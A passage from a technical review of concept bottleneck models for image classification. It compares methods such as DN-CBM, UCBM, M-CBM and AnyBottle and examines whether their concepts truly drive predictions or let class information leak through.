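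Rao and colleagues also ran an internal survey, asking 22 people whether the top pictures for each of 15 units and nine raw CLIP features had anything in common. Respondents found the units' pictures more coherent than the raw features' pictures. But the less closely a unit's vector matched its name, the less coherent its pictures were, and some of the worst-matched units fitted no clear concept. The worst-matched group contains about 2,000 of the 8,192 units, but the survey included only five of them.

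Even imperfect names can be useful for correcting a model. Rao and colleagues trained a DN-CBM to separate landbirds from waterbirds on pictures in which the background always matched the bird, and kept five concepts per class. For waterbirds these were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". Using only the bird concepts raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4% on test pictures in which the background did not always match, and from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds on land. Choosing which of ten concepts to keep is easy, but ImageNet would require the same judgement for a thousand classes.

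DN-CBM's concepts are also coarse. Rao and colleagues found none for details such as the parts of a bird, and they attribute this to the size and nature of CC3M. They suggest training an SAE with hundreds of thousands or even millions of concepts on far more images.

### UCBM: show the concept instead of naming it

Schrodi and colleagues' model, the Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Model (UCBM), works with ordinary backbones as well as CLIP because it doesn't need text. It finds concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation, an older relative of the SAE. If A is a table with one row of features per picture, the method looks for two tables without negative entries that minimise

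‖A − UC‖²

Each row of C is a concept, and U gives the amount of each concept in each picture. UCBM then scores each concept by the cosine similarity between the concept's row and the picture's features.

These similarities are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every concept would influence every prediction. UCBM therefore subtracts a learned offset from each similarity, keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. Early versions relied too much on a single concept, so training also switches concepts off at random to make the classifier use several.

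*Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) reports that UCBM reaches 79.32% accuracy on ImageNet with 42 active concepts out of 3,000, compared with 80.9% for the original network. Label-free CBM reached 78.09% on the same backbone, with an average of 4,238 concepts affecting the class scores for each image. The 2024 preprint of the UCBM paper used a different selection step and reported 79.03% with 21 active concepts.

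The backbone may make this result look better than it is. UCBM uses the newer pretrained ResNet50 weights, and Norrenbrock and colleagues found that that network's features already detect whole classes. With 3,000 concepts for 1,000 classes, some of UCBM's concepts could be class detectors too. However, the examples in the UCBM paper show parts and textures, such as a tiger's fur and a pineapple's leaves. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the saw blade from a photograph of a chainsaw, the matching concept's score fell from about 0.5 to 0.25.

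UCBM represents each concept by the image crops that score highest on it, without giving it a name. Schrodi and colleagues tried naming the concepts with GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images. Most of the names were good, but many were poor, especially for abstract concepts, so the researchers corrected names or wrote them by hand, which they acknowledge does not scale to large numbers of concepts.

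### Mechanistic CBM: treat the name as a hypothesis

DN-CBM uses an SAE's units directly as concept scores. De Santis and colleagues object that a unit's name is only a hypothesis about what the unit responds to, and is hard to test. Their Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM), published in March 2026, therefore uses the units to find candidate concepts, then trains a new concept layer on labels that match the names.

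**Extraction and pruning.** An SAE usually has many units that never respond to any training picture, or respond only to a few. M-CBM removes units that are active for too few pictures, and sets the cut-off by how well the remaining units preserve the network's performance:

1 − (L(â) − L(a)) / (L(0) − L(a))

L is the network's classification loss when its final layer receives the features in brackets. The result is 1 if the reconstruction works as well as the original features, and 0 if it works no better than a vector of zeros. Pruning may lower the result by at most about one percentage point. On ImageNet, pruning lowered it from 97.74% to 97.63%, so the discarded units contributed little.

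To name each remaining unit, M-CBM shows GPT-4.1 ten pictures that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the second group are random and half closely resemble the activating pictures, which should make the names more specific. GPT-4.1 must briefly describe the shared concept without using a class name. M-CBM then merges concepts whose names mean almost the same thing, which leaves 2,648 concepts for ImageNet.

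The highlighting can be misleading. For some units in the skin-lesion model, it marked the skin around a mole, and GPT-4.1 named these units after skin tones, apparently because it gave the highlighted area too much weight.

GPT-4.1 next labels about 1,000 pictures for each concept, marking the concept as present or absent in each picture. About 500 of the pictures activate the unit strongly. The others don't activate it, and half of these are again chosen for their similarity to the active ones. Each group covers a range of classes so that the concept doesn't become tied to one of them. GPT-4.1 receives the pictures in grids of 25, together with a grid of the unit's 25 strongest examples.

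For ImageNet this makes about 2.6 million labels, fewer than the 3.7 million that people produced for CUB-200. The ImageNet labels cover less than 0.1% of the 3.4 billion possible picture-concept pairs. Most concepts are absent from most pictures, so such a small sample would work badly if it were random. The SAE makes it useful by finding pictures that probably contain the concept.

**Masked training.** The concept layer is a single linear layer on the frozen backbone, and it learns only from pairs that have a label. If Ω is the set of labelled pairs, z the label (1 or 0) and ẑ the predicted probability, the loss is

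L = (1/|Ω|) Σ BCE(ẑᵢₖ, zᵢₖ), over all pairs (i, k) in Ω

where BCE is binary cross-entropy. A picture that GPT-4.1 checked only for antennas and control knobs affects the training of those two concepts and none of the other 2,646. VLG-CBM, by contrast, counts every unchecked concept as absent.

**Final layer.** M-CBM then freezes the concept layer and fits a sparse final layer with glm-saga and the same elastic-net penalty as Label-free CBM.

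M-CBM is closer to the second approach than its origin suggests. The concepts and the selection of pictures come from the network, but the concept layer learns GPT-4.1's judgements rather than the SAE's units. If GPT-4.1 misinterprets a unit, the finished model includes that misinterpretation as a concept. However, learning from GPT-4.1's judgements makes a concept's scores more likely to match its name, which matters more to a reader than whether the concept matches the original unit.

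### What the ImageNet result rests on

De Santis and colleagues compared models whose explanations were equally short. They adjusted each final layer until an average of five concepts accounted for 95% of the contributions to a class score, which they call an NCC of 5. They also averaged accuracy over six settings, from 5 to 30 concepts.

| Model | Backbone | Accuracy with 5 concepts | Average for 5 to 30 concepts |
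|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained network | ResNet50 | 76.15% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | ResNet50 | 72.18% | 73.64% |
| Label-free CBM | ResNet50 | 62.20% | 69.08% |
| DN-CBM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 60.23% | 69.98% |
| DN-CBM | CLIP ResNet50 | 46.71% | 57.24% |

The ten-point difference between M-CBM and Label-free CBM is a fair comparison because they share a backbone. The difference shrinks to under five points on average, which suggests that M-CBM's main strength is in short explanations. DN-CBM loses 19 to 26 points compared with its results when the number of concepts is unlimited. Its general concepts can identify ImageNet's classes when many are used together, but five are often not enough.

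The table omits M-CBM's closest rival on CUB-200, a version of VLG-CBM that checks every picture for every concept and scored 69.12% against M-CBM's 73.70%. De Santis and colleagues considered it too resource-intensive to run on ImageNet, and they left out the original VLG-CBM because its labels reveal the class.

M-CBM also does well against methods without named concepts. With an average of five non-zero weights per class, it reaches 71.23% accuracy. A sparse layer of about the same size on a ResNet50's raw features reached 58%, so the concept layer must recombine those features into ones much more useful for classification. M-CBM is still three points behind QPM, which retrains the backbone.

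It is less clear how much of M-CBM's accuracy comes from using the network's own concepts. De Santis and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models, replacing GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5. Accuracy with five concepts fell from 72.18% to 56.76%, below Label-free CBM, although the backbone and the extraction step stayed the same. InternVL3.5 gave more generic names, so more concepts merged and only 1,768 remained. Evidently, taking concepts from the trained network doesn't produce a good classifier unless the names and labels are also good.

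One of the paper's examples shows how the three methods explain the class "bridegroom" for the same picture:

| Model | Three strongest concepts and their contributions |
|---|---|
| M-CBM | bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet (4.07); group of people in celebratory or formal attire (2.06); men's suit jacket with dress shirt and necktie (1.62) |
| DN-CBM, ViT-B/16 | bridal (6.42); couple (2.05); bejing (1.12) |
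| Label-free CBM | a wedding (4.34); waiting at the altar (0.55); groom (0.35) |

M-CBM's explanation is the most informative of the three. It shows that the model's strongest evidence for a bridegroom is the bride, with the suit third. This reliance on the bride is questionable, and a user could reasonably expect the model to do worse on a groom photographed alone.

### What the labels cost

Naming costs about $0.02 per concept and labelling $0.14, so the 2,648 ImageNet concepts cost roughly $424. At two minutes per concept, labelling takes nearly four days if the requests run one after another. Other ways of labelling ImageNet would cost far more:

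| Labelling scheme for 2,648 concepts | Cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, about 1,000 pictures per concept, in grids of 25 | $370 |
| GPT-4.1, about 1,000 pictures per concept, one at a time | $9,250 |
| GPT-4.1, all 1.28 million pictures for every concept, in grids of 25 | about $475,000 |

De Santis and colleagues estimate that labelling every picture for every concept with VLG-CBM's object detector would take about 300 GPU-days. They call this computationally infeasible, which seems too strong. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $14,400, about a thirtieth of the price of the same coverage with GPT-4.1. That is expensive for a single baseline, but a well-funded group could afford it.

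The grids make the labels cheaper and worse. De Santis and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on CUB-200, where human labels exist:

| Prompt | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| Grid of 25, name only | 65.91% |
| Grid of 25, name and example pictures | 69.46% |
| One picture at a time, name and example pictures | 74.00% |

These figures probably understate the quality, because the CUB-200 labels contain many errors. The gain from showing one picture at a time is still large enough to suggest that M-CBM would improve if multimodal models became cheaper.

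An SAE unit may respond to something besides the named concept, so some of its example pictures may be misleading. To test the effect of such examples, the researchers replaced five of the 25 with pictures of a different concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the named concept as present in 23.2% of pictures that showed only the other concept, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negative pictures. The difference was not statistically significant, so a few misleading examples seem to do little harm.

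### AnyBottle: keep only the concepts the task needs

M-CBM still has more than 2,600 concepts, too many for a person to check. AnyBottle, which Stammer and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from the 8,192 units of an SAE and is designed to keep as few as possible. It adds concepts one at a time until the bottleneck performs about as well as its teacher, a second, unexplained classifier on the same backbone.

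In each round, AnyBottle first fits the teacher's outputs Y as closely as it can with a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far. The remainder R is what those concepts fail to explain. It then takes the pictures with the largest remainder and looks for regions that matter to the teacher but not to the bottleneck. Concepts that are active in those regions become candidates, and each gets the score

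s = ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖

where c lists the concept's scores for all pictures. A high value means that the concept varies with the errors that remain. AnyBottle adds the candidate with the highest score, retrains the final layer and starts the next round. On a ten-class dataset, the 11th round added a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and the 15th added small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

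In its last training step, AnyBottle trains the final layer to classify images from only the first concepts in the order. It repeatedly picks a random cut-off, sets all later concepts to zero and trains the layer on the rest, a technique called nested dropout. The classifier can then go through the concepts in order and stop once its confidence is high enough. It needed two active concepts to pass 90% confidence on a picture of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on a difficult picture of a polar bear.

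Naming comes last, when few concepts remain, so it can use a slower and more careful method. MAIA, an automated agent, can generate or edit images to test whether a unit responds to a property such as colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues still recommend that a person check the names, which is practical for a few dozen concepts.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts kept | Concepts per class | Accuracy relative to the teacher, in points |
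|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (ImageNet subset) | 10 | 34 | 3.4 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 (ImageNet subset) | 10 | 37 | 3.7 | −1.8 |
| Machines-15 (ImageNet subset) | 15 | 110 | 7.3 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 (ImageNet subset) | 20 | 76 | 3.8 | −0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | 1.6 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 7 | 447 | 64 | −2.2 |

Excluding the skin lesions, these ratios would imply between 1,600 and 7,300 concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the upper figure is most of the SAE's vocabulary. The number could be lower if more classes share concepts, as the flowers seem to. But it might be higher because the full dataset has more than a hundred dog breeds to separate, while Dogs-10 has only ten. The Multimodal CBM lost accuracy quickly with fewer than about 1,000 concepts, so a bottleneck of a few dozen is very unlikely to work at this scale.

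The selection procedure might also behave differently on ImageNet. For tasks with many classes, Stammer and colleagues suggest saving time by starting with one class-specific concept per class. The bottleneck would then start with 1,000 concepts, each chosen because it indicates a single class, so the explanations could repeat the prediction. Naming would also become harder, because running MAIA's experiments and having a person check every name would take much more work with a thousand or more concepts.

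## Does the prediction depend on the concepts?

In nearly all the models above, the weighted sum of concept scores produces the prediction (the main exception is Sarkar and colleagues' model, which predicts along a separate path). Sceptics don't dispute this, but they object that a score labelled "striped" can help to identify zebras without having anything to do with stripes. The explanation's labels would then be arbitrary, even though the sum is correct. Sceptics have shown that meaningless concepts can often reach the same accuracy as meaningful ones, at least on smaller datasets. If this is also true on ImageNet, high accuracy there is no evidence for a model's explanations.

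Leakage is class information that passes through the concept scores but isn't part of what the concepts mean. Some of it comes from simple algebra, and some from how designers label the training images.

### Two linear layers make one

Most CBMs for ImageNet put a linear concept layer on a frozen backbone and a linear final layer on top of that. If a is the backbone's feature vector, W_c holds the weights of the concept layer and W_F those of the final layer, the class scores are

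W_F(W_c a) = (W_F W_c)a = Wa

An ordinary linear classifier on the same features also has the form Wa, so training the final layer can produce weights that undo the concept layer and leave an ordinary classifier.

Take a backbone with two features and a class whose ordinary weights are W = [1, −1], so that its score is the first feature minus the second. Now insert two concepts with random weights, [2, 1] and [1, 1]. The final layer needs weights p and q such that

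p[2, 1] + q[1, 1] = [1, −1]

This means 2p + q = 1 and p + q = −1, so p = 2 and q = −3, and the model with W_F = [2, −3] restores W exactly. For a picture with features (3, 1), the ordinary classifier gives 3 − 1 = 2. The random concepts score 7 and 4, and the final layer gives 2 × 7 − 3 × 4 = 2. Naming these concepts "striped" and "has wings", or anything else, would not change any prediction.

The same calculation works for any number of features d, as long as there are at least d concepts and their weights are linearly independent, which random weights almost always are. The final layer is then W_F = WW_c⁺, where the pseudoinverse W_c⁺ undoes W_c.

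The concept layer and final layer of a linear CBM merge into a single matrix, which Tapli and colleagues call the linearity problem. If the final layer can use whatever weights it needs, which a sparse layer can't, the model can match a linear probe whatever its concepts mean. Its accuracy therefore can't distinguish good concepts from bad ones. Tapli and colleagues conclude that linear CBMs bypass their concepts entirely, but this is too strong. The merging doesn't show that any particular model's concepts are bad, because a concept layer that detected stripes perfectly would merge in the same way.

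### A bottleneck wider than the features

A bottleneck should restrict what reaches the classifier. On ImageNet, it usually has more outputs than inputs. The concept counts below come from De Santis and colleagues, who ran all three methods themselves:

| Dataset and model | Backbone features | Concepts | Concepts per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, M-CBM | 2,048 | 2,648 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet, Label-free CBM | 2,048 | 4,523 | 2.2 |
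| ImageNet, DN-CBM on CLIP's ResNet50 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| CUB-200, M-CBM | 512 | 278 | 0.5 |
| CUB-200, Label-free CBM | 512 | 208 | 0.4 |

A thousand classes seem to need at least a thousand concepts, so designers can't easily avoid this. On CUB-200, the same two methods use about half as many concepts as features, so the final layer cannot recover every feature.

Fewer concepts than features may still be enough to keep the original accuracy. According to Schmalwasser and colleagues' summary, Srivastava and colleagues, who developed VLG-CBM, proved that the expected error from using random weights in the concept layer falls to zero as the number of concepts K approaches the number of features d. This is plausible because K random directions span a subspace that contains, on average, K/d of the squared length of any fixed weight vector. A ResNet50 has 2,048 features, so 1,024 random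 concepts recover half of the squared length on average, and 2,048 recover all of it. De Santis and colleagues cite two other studies in which a final layer without a sparsity limit kept the original accuracy once K reached about d/2.

Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that even fewer concepts can be enough, because the features of real images don't fill the whole feature space. Suppose that in the two-feature example the second feature is always a third of the first, so every picture has features (3z, z) for some number z. A single random concept with weights [2, 1] then scores 7z. Dividing by 7 gives z, which determines both features, so this one meaningless concept is enough to recover the ordinary classifier's score of 2z.

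They prove the general version for features that lie in a flat m-dimensional subspace. With at least m random concepts, a suitable final layer can reconstruct every image's features exactly. For features on a curved surface, they use an existing theorem, under which the number of random concepts needed grows in proportion to m but only logarithmically with d. The curved case needs a more flexible classifier than the usual linear layer, and nobody knows exactly how close a ResNet50's features come to such a surface. The proof therefore shows how random concepts could work with a narrow bottleneck, but not how narrow the bottleneck could be on ImageNet.

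### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues tested whether meaningless concepts work in practice, using ImageNet100 and a ResNet50. One concept list contained 4,751 entries that GPT-3 had written for ImageNet. A second contained words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "mancipatio" and "magistrate", and a third contained 2,500 random strings of letters. A vision-language model, SAIL, scored every image against every entry, and a linear concept layer learned to reproduce those scores.

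Replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings made almost no difference to accuracy. The linear CBMs exceeded 85% with both the random strings and the Roman-law terms. In one example, the top five concepts for a picture were "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle".

Schmalwasser and colleagues drew the concept layer's weights from a normal distribution, froze them, and trained only the classifier on top. On CIFAR-100 with a CLIP ResNet50 backbone, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Concept bottleneck models trained with real concepts, including Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, did only marginally better than random weights for the same number of concepts.

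These results undermine the common practice of presenting a small accuracy gap as evidence for a CBM. They also explain why replacing GPT-3's concepts with ConceptNet's barely changed Label-free CBM's accuracy on ImageNet. Tapli and colleagues recommend that every CBM paper compare its concepts with irrelevant ones. This seems right, since the comparison requires only a second concept list and another training run.

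### Labels that give away the class

Leakage can also occur when an explanation uses only one or two concepts. De Santis and colleagues showed this with VLG-CBM, which checks each training image only for the concepts of its own class and labels all other concepts as absent.

They replaced every concept for CUB-200 with "bird" followed by a random English word, so that the object detector would sometimes find something. Suppose the list for the American goldfinch now contains "bird pizza". The detector looks for a bird pizza only in pictures of goldfinches, and may well draw a box around the bird. The training labels then mark "bird pizza" as present in many goldfinch pictures and absent from those of every other species, so a concept layer that learns these labels has learned to detect goldfinches.

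With these labels, VLG-CBM came close to the unexplained network's 76.67% accuracy while using one or two concepts per prediction, both with real concepts and with random words. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector check every picture for every concept, accuracy fell substantially for both lists. Real concepts then did slightly better than random words in short explanations.

A random word can still acquire a visual meaning in this experiment. If the detector usually detects a "bird pizza" in images of round yellow birds, the concept layer learns to recognise round yellow birds. The model then uses a real visual property under an absurd name. A reader sees only the name, so the explanation still doesn't tell them which property the model used.

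The Multimodal CBM's labels have the same weakness, since its main version also counts unchecked concepts as absent. Shi and colleagues compared this with masked training, which ignores the unchecked concepts. ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same, at 81.91% for the main version and 81.44% with masking.

Shi and colleagues then removed the scores of all unchecked concepts from both finished models. The main model's accuracy rose to 86.46%, while the masked model's fell by only 0.58 points to 80.86%, although 30.63% of its predictions changed. Choosing which concepts to remove requires knowing the picture's true class, so the 86.46% isn't a usable accuracy, and Shi and colleagues present it only as a diagnosis. The test still shows that two models with almost equal accuracy can use their concepts very differently. Shi and colleagues now recommend masking when labels are incomplete.

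Masking leaves some class information in the labels. If a concept belongs to only one class, all of its checked training examples still come from that class. M-CBM avoids this because its labelled images for each concept come from a range of classes.

### Limiting the length of an explanation

The final layer usually needs many non-zero weights to undo a random concept layer. In the two-feature example, it needed both. With only one non-zero weight, it could produce only multiples of [2, 1] or of [1, 1], and neither points in nearly the same direction as [1, −1].

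The restriction is much tighter on ImageNet. Suppose each class may use only the five most suitable of 4,500 random concepts on a ResNet50. If all directions in the feature space mattered equally, those five would capture only about 3% of the squared length of the weight vector they are meant to approximate. Real features are concentrated in fewer directions, so random concepts would do better than this, but still be at a serious disadvantage.

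Srivastava and colleagues therefore proposed comparing CBMs at the same number of effective concepts, or NEC. It is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σᵣ (number of concepts k with W_F[k, r] ≠ 0)

where C is the number of classes and r stands for one class. Researchers train the final layer with different sparsity penalties until the models they want to compare have the same NEC.

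De Santis and colleagues point out that NEC also limits the vocabulary of the whole model. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the model can use at most 15 concepts. That may be too few when a class looks different from picture to picture, such as ImageNet's pineapples, which can be peeled or growing in a field. Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), counts how many concepts matter in each decision. The contribution of concept k to class r is

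uₖ = |scoreₖ × W_F[k, r]|

NCC sorts these contributions from largest to smallest and counts how many it takes to reach a chosen share τ of their total. It then averages the counts over all images and classes. With invented numbers for one picture and the class "goldfinch", the count works like this:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow belly | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
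| black crown | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 75% |
| conical beak | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 93.75% |
| white wing bars | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 97.5% |
| webbed feet | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 98.75% |
| long tail | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 100% |
| long neck | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Six weights are non-zero, so this class adds 6 to the NEC average. With τ = 0.95, the first four concepts are enough, so this picture and class add 4 to the NCC average. If τ is 1, every non-zero contribution counts and NCC equals NEC.

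On ImageNet, the two measures give similar results. M-CBM uses 2,572 of its concepts at an NCC of 5 and 2,343 at an NEC of 5, and accuracy differs by about one point. Most explanations seem to be short at this setting. In the bridegroom example, the five largest contributions totaled 9.48, and the other 2,643 concepts together added only 0.26.

Limiting the number of concepts in an explanation helps reveal whether the concepts matter. On CUB-200, M-CBM's real concepts beat random words when NCC was between 3 and 5, but random words did about as well from about 10 concepts upwards. Label-free CBM's published ImageNet result uses 25 to 35 weights per class, which would be well inside the range where random words caught up on CUB-200. ImageNet has five times as many classes, so random words could catch up at a different number of concepts there.

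Leakage persists even when explanations are short. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that models with random words remain far more accurate than chance at every length, and suggest that more bottleneck layers might reduce leakage. Limiting the length doesn't help with VLG-CBM's original labels, because a single concept that detects the class is enough to predict it.

NCC also has a weakness on large datasets because it averages over all classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the predicted class makes up a thousandth of the average, so its explanation could be much longer than the reported figure. De Santis and colleagues mention that NCC can also use the predicted class alone, which seems better because people read the explanation of that class. The omitted 5% can also determine which of two classes with close scores the model predicts.

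### A non-linear concept layer

CBM-Suite's non-linear concept layer, which has a ReLU between two linear layers, is meant to solve the linearity problem. Replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points and made it vary more across ten training runs.

The drop shows that this model is more sensitive to its concept list than the linear model is. But it still reaches about 60% accuracy on a task where guessing would give 1%. The comparison also slightly favors the real concepts, because there were 4,751 of them and only 2,500 random strings.

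Tapli and colleagues say that the ReLU prevents the model from bypassing its concepts by multiplying matrices together. The ReLU only moves the problem back by one layer, because the class scores are W_F W₂ times the ReLU outputs, where W₂ is the second linear layer, and W_F and W₂ still merge into one matrix. With at least as many concepts as ReLU outputs, a final layer can recover those outputs whatever the concepts mean. The 25-point drop probably comes from training instead. The ReLU outputs are trained only to predict SAIL's scores, and training on scores for random strings apparently does little to preserve what distinguishes the classes. This effect is useful but depends on the data and the training recipe, so a different backbone or a wider layer could weaken it.

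CBM-Suite adds another risk by using a linear probe as a teacher, which rewards the final layer for recovering whatever the probe uses, even if no concept on the list describes it. Tapli and colleagues themselves say models trained this way need further tests for leakage.

### Screening the list before training

CBM-Suite also includes a check on the concept list that doesn't require training a CBM. A vision-language model scores each picture against the list, and the check keeps the 100 highest scores. A softmax turns them into shares p that add up to 1, and their entropy is

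H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

If a few concepts fit a picture much better than the rest, H is low. If all 100 fit equally well, H reaches its maximum of about 4.61. Tapli and colleagues expect relevant lists to have a lower average entropy, and report these values for ImageNet100:

| Vision-language model | GPT-3's concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
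| SigLIP | 4.494 | 4.534 | 4.522 |
| FLAIR | 4.545 | 4.511 | 4.565 |

The check works well with SAIL, but with CLIP, GPT-3's concepts and those about Roman law are practically tied. With FLAIR, the concepts about Roman law appear more relevant to ImageNet than the concepts written for it. Tapli and colleagues describe the separation as consistent across models, but their figures don't support that.

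They also used entropy to clean up a list for CUB-200 in which a quarter of the entries were random words. Random words made up 17.9% of the entries this method removed, compared with 13.7% of those removed at random. Both figures are oddly low, since about 25% of randomly removed entries should be random words. The check may detect a wholly unsuitable list with the right vision-language model, but it can't show whether a trained classifier uses a good list as intended.

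### Changing the scores by hand

Interventions test a trained model more directly. If the prediction depends on the concepts, correcting a concept score should make the prediction more accurate. Shi and colleagues ran one of the few full-scale experiments on this question, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

For each picture, the researchers raised the score of every concept that their labels marked as present by δ/2, where δ is the 90th percentile of the model's positive concept scores. They then classified the picture again with five concepts per decision. As a control, they shuffled which label went with which concept, so that the same number of scores went up for each picture, but for the wrong concepts.

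| Dataset | No change | Labelled concepts raised | Shuffled concepts raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.74% | 87.06% | 81.08% |
| CUB-200 | 76.46% | 83.16% | 53.54% |

On ImageNet, the intervention corrected 41.08% of the errors and changed 2.67% of the originally correct predictions. Shi and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the match between concept names and scores.

The control rules out the possibility that raising any set of scores would help, but it doesn't rule out leakage. If the detector checked the test pictures only for the concepts of their own class, as it did with the training pictures, the list of concepts to raise contains information about the correct answer. Raising the goldfinch's concepts on a picture of a goldfinch should help even if those concepts have names like "bird pizza". Shuffling destroys both this class information and the meaning of the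 concepts, so the control can't show which of them improved the predictions.

A better control would swap the labels between pictures of the same class. One goldfinch would receive another's labels, which would keep the class information but get the details of the individual picture wrong. If accuracy rose as much as it does with the picture's own labels, the gain would be coming from the class information. The test would be most useful for classes with varied pictures, such as teapots of different colours.

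Single examples are easier to interpret but show less about the model as a whole. The Multimodal CBM classified one picture as a barbershop because the concept "a sign that says barbershop" had a strong score. No such sign was visible, so the score must have come from something else. Setting that concept's weight for "barbershop" to 0 corrected the prediction, which shows that the prediction depended on the score.

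### Keeping or removing the top concepts

Shi and colleagues also describe two tests that delete concepts, again on the full ImageNet validation set. The sufficiency test keeps only the concepts that contributed most to a prediction. The prediction should stay the same if those concepts were the main evidence. The comprehensiveness test removes the top concepts, which should reduce accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The random choices come only from concepts that contributed positively, so the comparison is stricter than one that draws from all concepts.

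Both tests suit explanations whose connection to the prediction is uncertain, such as saliency maps. The Multimodal CBM has this connection by design, because it adds up only five concepts for each class score. Keeping only the predicted class's five concepts leaves its sum unchanged and can only lower the sums of the other classes, so the prediction should stay the same regardless of what the concepts mean, apart from effects of rescaling the scores. Removing those five removes the predicted class's entire sum, so accuracy should fall.

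A model with random strings for concepts could therefore pass both tests. Both tests are better than Sarkar and colleagues' deletion test in one respect, because the scores they delete do produce the model's prediction. They can confirm that an explanation lists the right terms of the sum but can't detect leakage.

### Replacing the final layer with a fixed rule

A trained final layer can compensate for inaccurate concept scores. In a study that appeared in June 2026, Schmalwasser and colleagues prevented this by replacing the layer with a fixed rule. They used the synthetic Elements dataset, where each class is a combination of shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. The correct rule for deriving classes from concepts is known, so a model with accurate concept scores should classify just as well with this rule as with its own final layer.

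| How the concept layer learned | Accuracy with the trained final layer | Accuracy with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the same dataset | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| Label-free CBM with DINOv3's scores | 100% | 78% |
| Label-free CBM with CLIP's scores | 99% | 54% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 100% | 21% |
| VLG-CBM with Grounding DINO's labels | 100% | 4% |

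All six models are practically perfect by ordinary accuracy. With the fixed rule, however, VLG-CBM does barely better than guessing, which would give about 3%, so its trained final layer must have been using the concept scores in a way that had little to do with the concepts' names.

Elements is a hard test for VLG-CBM. Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues note that it struggles with geometric shapes on a white background, so the 4% doesn't estimate how VLG-CBM would do on birds or ImageNet. The test also can't separate leakage from mistakes in the concept scores, and Schmalwasser and colleagues stress that either can occur without the other. But on other datasets too, a trained final layer can reach perfect accuracy with nearly useless concept scores.

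Running the same test on ImageNet would require a rule that assigns concepts to its 1,000 classes. A class-level concept table could provide one, but its entries would be wrong for many individual pictures, so even a model with perfect concept scores would make mistakes.

### What would settle the question

The most informative experiment would compare real and random concepts on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with explanations of equal length, measured for the predicted class. Both models should use the same backbone, number of concepts and labelling procedure, and the labels should not depend on an image's class. Several lists of random concepts would be better than one, because some nonsense words may happen to pick out useful visual properties.

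M-CBM is a natural candidate for a random-word comparison on ImageNet, since De Santis and colleagues have already run one on CUB-200. They left out the example pictures when they labelled random words, so that the pictures couldn't reveal the original concepts, and an ImageNet version should do the same. Labelling as many random words as M-CBM has ImageNet concepts would cost about $370.

Some indirect evidence suggests that meaningless concepts would reduce accuracy more on ImageNet than on CUB-200. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, accuracy with five concepts fell by 2.3 points on CUB-200 and 15.4 points on ImageNet. They suggest that smaller datasets may be more prone to leakage because separating their classes takes less information. However, the concept lists also shrank, which confounds the comparison.

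The Multimodal CBM's vocabulary tests point in a similar direction for small vocabularies. Besides the ranked selections, Shi and colleagues retrained the model on random selections from the same concepts:

| Concepts kept | Highest-ranked concepts | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.33% | 64.69% |
| 1,000 | 77.54% | 74.61% |
| 2,000 | 80.38% | 80.01% |
| 3,000 | 80.89% | 81.51% |

The choice of concepts matters when there are 500 or 1,000 of them, but hardly at all when there are 2,000 or more, even though each decision uses only five. These were all real concepts with class-specific labels, so the result doesn't show how well nonsense words would work.

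M-CBM reaches 72.18% accuracy on ImageNet with five concepts per explanation. This would be almost no evidence that its predictions depend on what the concepts mean if random words reached 70% under the same conditions. If random words reached only 20%, most of M-CBM's accuracy would have to come from concepts that describe something real in the pictures.

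## Do the concepts detect what their names say?

A prediction can depend entirely on a concept score that has the wrong name. Suppose a model recognises zebras by a score called "striped", but the score responds to dry grass. Setting the score to 0 changes the prediction, so the model passes a test of whether its concepts matter. The explanation is still false, and a user who believes it would wrongly expect the model to recognise a zebra standing on concrete.

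Researchers could check a "stripes" concept by comparing its scores with people's labels of which pictures show stripes. ImageNet has no such labels, so they compare the scores with labels from other models or test on CUB-200, a bird dataset that has attribute labels for every photograph and the positions of 15 body parts.

### Grading concepts with a model's labels

De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label test pictures the same way as the training pictures, then measured how well M-CBM's concept scores matched those labels. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it, which is 50% for guessing. Suppose three striped pictures score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two plain ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The striped picture scores higher in five of the six striped-plain pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 83%.

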